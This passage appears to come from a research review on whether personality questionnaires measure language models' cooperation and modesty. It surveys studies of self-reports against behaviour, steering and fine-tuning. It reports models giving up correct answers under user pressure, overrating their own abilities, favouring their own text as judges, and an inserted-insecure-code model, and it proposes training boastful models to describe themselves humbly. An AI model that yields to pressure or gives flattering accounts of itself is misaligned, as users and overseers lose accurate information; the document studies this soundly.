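Contreras compared 25 models on the questionnaire about chatbot behaviour, which covers habits such as hedging, refusing and adding unrequested material. Its items don't presuppose a body or a social life, so that problem can't explain a poor result. The five scales had alphas of .93 to .97. To measure behaviour, Contreras collected five replies from each model to each of 20 everyday prompts, 2,500 in all. Three language models judged all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

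| Scale | Self-report with human ratings | Model judges with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 |

The average correlation between the models' self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95 per cent interval from −.07 to .18. The fair human comparison is between people's self-reports and ratings by their acquaintances. In Johnson's sample, these correlated .37 for the average facet and .25 for cooperation, both above the models' interval.

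Unreliable ratings do not explain the gap. Correcting the figure for deference gives

−.10 / √(.974 × .31) = −.18

which is still on the wrong side of zero. Guardedness is more telling, because people agreed best about it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters placed it slightly above average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71 per cent of the highest value possible given the ratings' unreliability, although with 25 models the interval includes zero. Unlike modesty, verbosity is easy to see and attracts little praise or blame.

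The deference scale is also less relevant to compliance than its name suggests. A high score reflects self-reports of staying within the scope of a request and withholding judgement. A model could do both and still refuse to give up a correct answer.

Contreras found that models' self-reports of responsiveness correlated .53 with ratings from model judges but only .18 with ratings from people who read the same replies. The difference is just significant (p = .04) in a single test, uncorrected for the other comparisons. If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked a modesty scale against a model's ratings could find support that human readers would not confirm.

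Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reached a similar result with questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They gave the questionnaires to 17 models and paired each questionnaire with an ordinary request. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on moral dilemmas. Questionnaire scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people, at .47 for sexism and racism. But their correlations with behaviour were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity.

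The negative signs are somewhat uncertain. One model could not do the tasks, and with the remaining 16, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be significant. Each questionnaire was also compared with only one task, and counting warm words in a letter is a narrow measure of sexism. But positive correlations of a useful size should have been visible in at least one of the three areas.

Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's trained caution, while a request for a reference letter does not. Similarly, a model may reject the item "Insult people" because it looks like a test of manners. That answer would tell us little about how polite the model is forty turns into an argument.

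### When the question gives itself away

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether models recognise what an item measures. They showed seven models a BFI item and the definition of a trait, and asked whether the item measured the trait. The models scored .83 on average, on an index where 1 is perfect. When the items were replaced with realistic replies to users that reflect the same traits, the score was .09. One of the BFI items for agreeableness mentions "a forgiving nature", which is also part of the compliance facet.

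Those replies came from a collection of 104 real queries with five possible answers each. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how well each answer matched their own thinking, which showed which answers appeal to agreeable people, which to anxious people, and so on. Song and colleagues measured the probability that each of eight open models would produce each answer. A model's agreeableness in this sense is the average log-probability of the agreeable answers:

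score = average over queries of [average of log P(answer | query)]

They ranked the five traits in each model by this score and again by the BFI. The two rankings correlated .26 on average, compared with .77 between the long BFI and a ten-item version. Correlations for single models ranged from −.50 to .90, but these are worth little individually because, with only five traits to rank, even .90 is not significant on a two-sided test.

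The team also rewrote the BFI items to make the trait less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait that an item belonged to explained 49 per cent of the variation in a model's scores on the original items, but 24 per cent on the rewritten ones. The rewritten items may also be poorer measures of the trait, which would lower the figure too. Even so, a good part of the consistency that makes these profiles look like personality seems to depend on words that make the trait obvious, and the cooperation and modesty items contain many such words.

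Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, argue that models answer questions about themselves by drawing on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. They asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user pushes back, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer in each academic subject.

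When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated .03 with their actual behaviour on the sycophancy test and .04 across all nine tests. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give way 0 per cent of the time in every subject. When the models saw the exact questions, the correlation for sycophancy rose to .37, but it was .43 when they predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general" on the same questions instead of their own. The average behaviour of the other models predicted a model's sycophancy better than either, at .67.

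The yielding was therefore predictable, since models tend to yield on the same subjects. But a model had no special information about its own tendency, and larger models did no better. Of the four explanations of a humble answer, this pattern fits a trained self-description better than a lasting disposition that the model can report.

Blandfort and Pawar ask whether a model knows the subjects on which it yields most, whereas a cooperation score compares how much different models yield. A model could be right that it rarely gives way without knowing where it does so most. But Llama's answer of zero was wrong, and answers of that sort also produce a perfect facet score.

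### Compliance and giving way

*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) measured yielding directly in ten small open models (1.7 to 9 billion parameters). Each model stated an opinion on debatable questions, such as whether remote work is more productive than office work. The user then objected five times, first with polite disagreement, then with confident contradiction, an appeal to authority, emotional pressure and finally an attack on the model's competence. Jeong recorded the share of topics on which the model reversed its opinion.

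Other tests measured whether a model obeys rules such as writing exactly three sentences, and whether its answers keep their quality when a question contains a false premise. Jeong calls obeying such rules "formal compliance" and yielding "stance compliance". Only stance compliance relates to the compliance facet, since obeying a formatting rule is instruction-following. The table covers the nine post-trained models.

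| Model | Instruction-following (0–1) | Opinions reversed | Quality kept despite false premises (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | .90 | 100% | .93 |
| Mistral 7B | .89 | 70% | .85 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | .68 | 70% | .83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .93 | 50% | .97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .84 | 50% | .93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | .83 | 30% | .97 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | .87 | 0% | .90 |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | .74 | 0% | .93 |
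| Qwen3 8B | .95 | 0% | .81 |

Instruction-following and yielding correlated at .002, and Jeong calls them fully independent. Nine models are too few to show that, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about −.66 to +.67. Jeong also concedes that the instruction-following scores lie close together, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The table does support the smaller claim that models can follow instructions well and still differ in yielding, since Qwen3 and Gemma 2 both follow instructions well, but Qwen3 never changed its opinion and Gemma 2 always did.

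Models also yield in more than one way. Gemma 2 gave up every opinion but handled false premises well, while Qwen3 gave up no opinions and handled false premises worst. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two columns works out at about .07. A user could not learn from a single compliance score which kind of pressure a model resists.

The measure of yielding has two weaknesses. First, a script looked for key words to decide whether an opinion had changed, and no person checked its decisions. Second, one objection cites the *Harvard Business Review* and McKinsey, and it may be sensible for a model to reconsider an open question after hearing of contrary research. The MMLU test used by Blandfort and Pawar avoids the second problem because the model starts with the right answer.

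Jeong writes that a model's self-reported agreeableness would not predict whether it reverses its opinion under pressure. That may be true, but Jeong did not give these models an agreeableness questionnaire. Han and Kocielnik did use one and found no reliable link between agreeableness scores and changing sides, but they scored the whole domain, not its separate facets, and compared runs of the same model. No published study appears to have correlated default assistants' cooperation scores with how often they give way.

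*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It examines whether agreeableness drives sycophancy in models that play characters, and it names cooperation among the facets of the IPIP questionnaire. A link between agreeableness and sycophancy in these characters would show whether a model plays an agreeable character convincingly, including the character's tendency to give way, but not whether the assistant's own score predicts the assistant's behavior.

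In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), chatbots that people rated higher for sycophancy were also rated higher for agreeableness and empathy, but not for trust. This gives some support to the idea that agreeable assistants flatter and give way. However, a rater who likes a chatbot's manner may rate it higher on several scales at once. Because the ratings come from observers, they also offer no support for the chatbots' descriptions of themselves.

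A fair test of the cooperation scale would also have to measure hostility, because its short-form items are about hostility. The scale might fail to predict yielding but still predict which models become hostile when a user insults them for 20 turns, which none of these experiments measured.

### Modesty and overrating oneself

Assistants that deny thinking highly of themselves still tend to overestimate what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting a task, and every model was overconfident. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they would pass, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except for the Claude family. Only some models lowered their estimates after failing tasks earlier in the conversation.

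Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models would take on a task when failure was penalized. The models chose roughly as a rational agent would have, given their estimates of their chances of success, and did badly because those estimates were too high. This makes it less likely that the models were simply eager to help while privately expecting to fail.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models choosing whether to solve or delegate each question, before attempting it, all chose to solve more questions than they answered correctly in a separate test. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the estimates collected by Barkan and colleagues, because a model could do this without overrating itself. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of getting each question right, estimates that chance accurately, and keeps every question it is more likely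 than not to get right, it will keep them all and answer about 60 per cent correctly.

An overconfident model isn't necessarily immodest, because it might be just as optimistic about every other AI system. Blandfort and Pawar asked models the same questions about themselves and about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' predictions for themselves were .15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions for AI in general. On the evaluation of ability, where a high rate is desirable, their predictions for themselves were higher. A person who answered this way would be claiming to be better behaved and more able than their peers.

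The researchers added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated. It does not show that any particular model was wrong, since some models are better than average. But they cannot all be better than average, and models generally shifted towards a flattering answer.

Models may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models acting as judges recognise and favour text they have written. Because of this risk, Contreras did not let the three judges rate models made by their own developers. However, researchers disagree about whether models reliably recognise their own writing. A judge might prefer a familiar style without identifying its author, which would be a grading bias and only loosely a form of conceit.

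All of this sits badly with the humble self-descriptions that assistants tend to give, but it doesn't prove that the modesty scale fails. The scale could still rank models correctly if those with the lowest modesty scores overrated themselves most. To find out, a researcher could take the gap between a model's forecast for itself and its forecast for AI in general, and subtract the real gap:

overclaiming = (own forecast − general forecast) − (own result − average result)

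Suppose a model expects to solve 85 per cent of a set of problems and expects AI agents in general to solve 75 per cent, while the true figures are 72 and 70. It expects a lead of 10 points but has a lead of 2, so it overclaims by 8. A model that accurately predicts its lead would score zero, so the measure separates justified confidence from conceit. Blandfort and Pawar have published their measurements and the predictions they collected, but a study would still need the models' modesty scores from a questionnaire. No published study appears to have compared such scores with overclaiming, self-praise or any other sign that models overrate themselves.

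## What happens to the scores when a model is deliberately changed

Comparing existing models can show whether modest answers and modest conduct go together, but not whether the same thing produces both. To test the causal condition that Borsboom and colleagues set, researchers have to change a model and see what happens to its answers. A modesty scale that measures a disposition should pass two tests. The score should move when researchers change how the model behaves, and it should stay where it is when they change only how the model describes itself. For small changes,

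change in score = p × ΔS + q × ΔD

Here ΔD is the change in the disposition, and ΔS is the change that researchers make directly to the self-description. The score responds to ΔS with strength p and to ΔD with strength q. The ordinary reading of a facet score is correct only if q is large and p is close to zero. Most published experiments change S and D together, so they cannot separate p from q.

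### Describing a character in the prompt

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) described characters to five models in the system prompt, the standing instruction given before a conversation. They reused the 104 pairs of opposite adjectives from Serapio-García's prompts, which cover all thirty facets. The agreeable character is therefore again both cooperative and humble, and its opposite is uncooperative and self-important.

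Each model then took the 300-item IPIP-NEO and several capability and safety tests. In the sycophancy test, the researchers disputed the model's answers to factual multiple-choice questions and counted how often it changed them. The table gives results for the low prompt, no prompt and the high prompt, in that order.

| Model | Agreeableness score (1–5) | Answers changed when challenged |
|---|---|---|
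| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 / 4.13 / 4.92 | 1.6% / 9.5% / 16.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.33 / 4.15 / 4.97 | 6.4% / 79.2% / 92.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.47 / 4.03 / 4.78 | 58.1% / 91.7% / 91.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 / 4.03 / 4.88 | 23.9% / 62.5% / 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 / 3.17 / 4.72 | 13.2% / 40.5% / 40.0% |

We would expect these questionnaire scores from any model that understands adjectives. The sycophancy results are more interesting, because Han's team had found that agreeable personas hardly affected how often models changed sides on moral dilemmas. Here the disagreeable character gave in less often in all five models, while the agreeable one gave in clearly more often than the default assistant in only two.

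Part of the drop in yielding has little to do with being disagreeable. A prompt that set agreeableness to neutral also reduced yielding in every model. In DeepSeek-V3, the yielding rate fell from 40.5 to 26.1 per cent, although the agreeableness score barely changed (3.17 to 3.00). In Llama 3 70B, a neutral prompt about extraversion halved the rate.

GPT-4.1's agreeableness score can also be badly misleading, because it can fall while the model gives way on most of its answers. When the prompt described someone low in conscientiousness, the model changed 98.8 per cent of its answers, while its agreeableness score dropped to 2.85. When the prompt combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism, the score was 1.13, close to the minimum, and the model still gave way 81.9 per cent of the time. Across all nineteen conditions, its agreeableness score and its rate of yielding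 correlate at about −.50. Without the three conditions that include low conscientiousness, the correlation is about +.50. (Both figures are calculated from the published tables.) The low-conscientiousness prompt begins with "extremely unsure", which may be enough to explain the yielding.

The low-agreeableness prompt also cut accuracy on a test of commonsense morality by 20 to 32 percentage points. Accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than 5 points in four models and by 11 in Llama 3 8B. But the prompt tells the model to be "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", so the lower morality scores may just show that the models followed instructions.

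Fitz and colleagues published no scores for cooperation or modesty. Their closest measure to modesty is a nine-item narcissism scale. The agreeable prompt describes a humble person, and in four models it lowered narcissism, as it should. In Llama 3 8B it raised narcissism from 3.00 to 3.78, which is higher than the 3.22 the model scored when the prompt called it self-important. Small models can therefore get the facet wrong even when the prompt names it and the domain score moves in the right direction.

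### Writing the score into the prompt

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, published in *Scientific Reports* in June 2026, steered personality with numbers instead of adjectives. Sakai and colleagues first measured GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the BFI. They then had each model play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each model played ten-round matches against five fixed strategies, which ranged from always cooperating to always defecting.

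The researchers set agreeableness by listing the model's five trait scores in the prompt and replacing the agreeableness score with 1 or 5. With a score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less than before. With a score of 5, cooperation generally increased, though the newer models conceded less to opponents who exploited them. No other trait had such a strong and consistent effect.

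In an earlier and more revealing stage of the study, the researchers told each model its own unaltered BFI scores. All three models then cooperated more, although hearing the scores should have made little difference if they described dispositions already at work in the game. GPT-5 had often defected in the final round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate, but after seeing its scores it almost always cooperated with opponents who reciprocated. Any mention of personality may make a model treat the game as a social occasion, and a prompt with average human scores would have tested that.

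### Is the model only following the description?

A sceptic can explain all of these results without dispositions by saying that the researchers described a character and the models played it. In the equation above, the prompt sets S directly, and the model then repeats S in different words when it answers the questionnaire. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-CHAT*, noticed this problem with prompts that spell a trait out. Three such prompts produced strong questionnaire scores, but many of the prompts' key words also appeared in the questionnaires.

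Sakai's team replies that a model that merely matched "agreeable" with "cooperate" would cooperate with everyone, whereas their models adjusted to the opponent. This rules out very crude matching but not role-play, because a well-written agreeable character would also stop trusting someone who cheats every round. At an agreeableness of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected even against an opponent that always cooperated, as crude matching predicts.

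The better reply is that behaviour changed as well as answers. If a description makes a model stand by its facts or betray its partner, that may be all that matters to a company that deploys a persona. But the prompt caused both the score and the behaviour, so this doesn't show that scores reflect behaviour in a default assistant, which has been given no description. The low-conscientiousness results show that scores and behaviour can diverge even when the same prompt has set both.

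### Training on a hundred thousand dialogues

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so in principle the new behaviour needs no prompt. Li and colleagues wanted their training data to reflect how people with different traits write. They started with 846,304 Facebook posts by people whose Big Five scores were known, and trained a small Llama model on them for each trait. These models then helped a larger Llama model to write replies in 10,000 everyday scenarios. At each step, the researchers combined the two models' raw scores for every possible next token:

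combined score = large model's score + 0.5 × small model's score

Each scenario has a reply for the high and the low level of each of five traits, which makes 100,000 dialogues in total. In one scenario, a man asks a friend he has helped how she feels. She thanks him warmly in the agreeable reply and accuses him of trying to get on her good side in the disagreeable one.

The team trained Llama 3 models on the dialogues in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the replies, and preference optimisation teaches it to favour a reply at the desired level over one at the opposite level. The table gives results for Llama 3 70B on the 120-item IPIP-NEO and a set of reasoning tests, with the low-agreeableness version first.

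| Method | Agreeableness score | Average on reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.0 | 54.5 |
| Prompt that names the trait | 1.1 / 4.8 | 50.5 / 53.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.0 / 4.9 | 57.2 / 60.4 |
| Preference optimisation | 1.0 / 4.9 | 51.3 / 49.7 |

The agreeable version was better at reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, with the widest gap in mathematics (65.0 against 58.7). After preference optimisation, the disagreeable version was slightly better on average. The two kinds of training gave identical agreeableness scores, so nobody could have predicted from those scores which version would reason better.

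Training this 70-billion-parameter model on 100,000 dialogues shifted its questionnaire scores hardly more than a one-line prompt did. The size of the shift matters less here than a flaw in the comparison: every training dialogue came with an instruction naming the trait and its level, and the researchers used the same instruction when they gave the questionnaire. A model told that it is a person with high agreeableness would score high without any training. The comparison still needs a test in which the trained model takes the questionnaire with no instruction, or with the opposite label.

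In another condition of the same study, the researchers showed an untrained Llama 3 70B ten of the dialogues and told it only that people like it had responded in this way. It scored 4.3 on agreeableness after agreeable examples and 2.1 after disagreeable ones. The model had apparently inferred from the conduct in the dialogues how such a person would fill in a questionnaire. But the examples were still in its context, so it may simply have been continuing the character in them.

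### Changing the model from the inside

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it writes, without adding any description to the text. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable ideas.

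Their study covers all thirty NEO PI-R facets, including compliance and modesty, but only in preparing the data. Experts matched everyday situations to facets. A language model then wrote two reactions to each situation, one typical of a high scorer on that facet and one of a low scorer. For agreeableness, the team pooled 500 pairs from the six facets and looked for features that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other. They settled on a single feature for the whole domain and added it to the activity of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

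new state = old state + α × φ × w

Here w is the feature's direction, φ is the highest activation it reached in training, and α is the strength, which the researchers set to +5 or −5.

The effect of steering was tested with TRAIT, a questionnaire in which the model chooses between responses to a situation. The unaltered model chose agreeable options 70.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 78.5 per cent with positive steering and fell to 62.8 per cent with negative steering. A simpler method, which adds the average difference in the model's activity between agreeable and disagreeable text, had a larger effect, raising the figure to 80.7 per cent and lowering it to 42.2 per cent.

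A feature that changes answers in both directions is causal evidence, and an adjective in the prompt can't explain the effect. But it's unclear what the feature represents. The words that activated it most often include "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", while "humility" was among the strongest triggers in only 3 per cent of the relevant sentences. That looks more like warmth than compliance or modesty. Zhang and colleagues also kept only features that changed how the model said it would behave, so the feature could make the model play a warm character, much as an adjective in the prompt does.

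The effects on social skills are less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They report better anger management, which is relevant to compliance, but positive steering left that score unchanged at .515, and negative steering lowered it to .294. These scores are consistent with 17 correct answers out of 33 and 10 out of 34, a difference that chance could plausibly produce.

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) gives a stronger result on conduct. Steering a model's internal activity towards agreeableness during a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma raised the median rate of forgiveness from 0 to .75 and lowered retaliation from 1.00 to .25. The model also became easier to exploit (the rate rose from 0 to .44). Forgiving and not retaliating are two parts of the compliance facet, so this seems to be the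 closest anyone has come to changing compliance itself. To validate the cooperation scale, researchers would have to show that its score rises with forgiveness under the same steering. No published study appears to have done this kind of test for compliance or modesty.

### Training a behaviour without naming it

In "Tell me about yourself" (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to show a behaviour without ever naming it, then asked the models about it. One set of models learned to make risky choices and, when asked to describe their predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, answered that they were risk-seeking (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could state that it writes insecure code.

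Plunkett and colleagues later extended this to numbers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for the options' attributes. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that a model could describe its taste for risk even when training had changed only one steering vector.

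These results matter for the facets because the models' behavior changed first and their self-descriptions followed. They are the best evidence that q can be greater than zero in a language model. But none concerns compliance or modesty, and the questions closely matched what the models had been trained to do. Questions about lotteries for a model that has learned to gamble are much more specific than questions about whether a model boasts about its virtues.

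That gap may be important. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adapter, which changes the model's weights along a single direction, is enough to produce such self-descriptions, but that the self-descriptions depended on the domain of the training. The paper suggests that models may be adopting a persona for a particular context instead of acquiring a unified awareness of themselves. A model trained to oversell its code might then admit to overselling code but deny, in answer to a general questionnaire item, that it ever boasts.

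Researchers disagree about whether accurate self-reports of this kind amount to introspection. Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behaviour better than other models do, even when the others have been trained on records of that behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) objects that accuracy alone is weak evidence, and calls for proof that the decision and the report share some computation. It cites a study of judgements about language in which the advantage of self-report came largely from similarity between models. But a questionnaire can be valid without introspection. A persona that shaped both conduct and answers would meet the causal condition if it lasted.

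Models are much worse at describing tendencies that nobody deliberately trained into them. In tests by Blandfort and Pawar, models could predict almost nothing specific about when they would give way to a user. Training models on records of their own behaviour taught them to make narrow predictions about themselves, but it also changed the behaviour they were predicting, and the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviour.

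These findings are compatible. Betley's models learned a single habit from examples that all showed it. A commercial assistant yields less consistently, and its developers have probably also trained it on how to talk about itself. The positive results show that a model's behavior can shape how it describes itself, but the negative results suggest that this mostly hasn't happened in ordinary assistants.

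### An experiment on modesty

A direct test of the modesty scale would train conduct and self-description separately. But boasting is talking about oneself, so transcripts of boasts would teach self-descriptions too. Training on choices, as Betley did with lotteries, could avoid this. The model could see two essays that independent graders rated equally good, one labelled as its own, and pick the better one. It could divide credit for a joint project to which both partners contributed equally, or decide whether it or an equally able system should take on a task. Every answer would be a letter or a number, with no adjectives in the training text.

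Researchers would make four kinds of copy from each starting model. Boastful copies would learn to favour themselves in about 80 per cent of the choices, and unassuming copies in about 20 per cent. The other two kinds would learn to describe themselves in general terms, one as superior and the other as ordinary, while training on the same choices with an even split to keep their behaviour unchanged. Five starting models from different developers, with five copies of each kind made from each, would give 100 copies. This would not be expensive if small adapters are enough.

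Before giving any questionnaire, the researchers would have to check that the training worked. Raters who did not know which copy they were reading would count self-praise in tasks outside the training, such as summaries of the model's own code. The researchers could also compare how far each copy expected to outperform other systems with how far it did. If the boastful copies boasted only when comparing essays, they would have acquired a habit rather than a disposition, and an unchanged modesty score would not show whether the questionnaire measures modesty.

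The questionnaire would need, say, twelve modest and twelve boastful statements, each presented in a fresh chat with no persona and none of the wording from the training. Each copy's score would be 3 + (F − R) / 2, the earlier formula that removes the effect of a habit of agreeing. Here F is the average answer to the modest statements and R is the average answer to the boastful ones.

Suppose that, on a five-point scale, the copies trained to be unassuming average 4.2 on items describing a modest person and 2.0 on items describing an immodest one, while the copies trained to boast average 3.4 and 3.2. With the second set of items reverse-scored, the modesty scores are 4.1 and 3.1, so training has produced a one-point difference. Asking the copies the same questions about AI assistants in general would show whether training had changed how they describe themselves or how they describe all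 such systems. Cooperation items would show whether the shift was specific to modesty.

| Boastful and unassuming conduct | Boastful and humble self-descriptions | What the scale responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Scores differ | Scores stay the same | The disposition |
| Scores differ | Scores differ | Both, so a single score is ambiguous |
| Scores stay the same | Scores differ | The trained self-description |
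| Scores stay the same | Scores stay the same | Neither |

The second row seems the most likely, because models have both reported habits they were trained to have and repeated descriptions given in their prompts. In that case, the sizes of the two effects would matter more than whether they exist. Researchers could estimate them by varying the share of self-favouring choices in the training from 20 to 80 per cent and checking whether the modesty score changes with it.

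One more group would resemble the assistants people use. The researchers would train the boastful copies to speak humbly of themselves, then confirm that they still overrate their own work. If their modesty scores then matched those of the unassuming copies, a high score from a commercial assistant would not show whether the model is modest or only trained to sound modest while still overrating its work.
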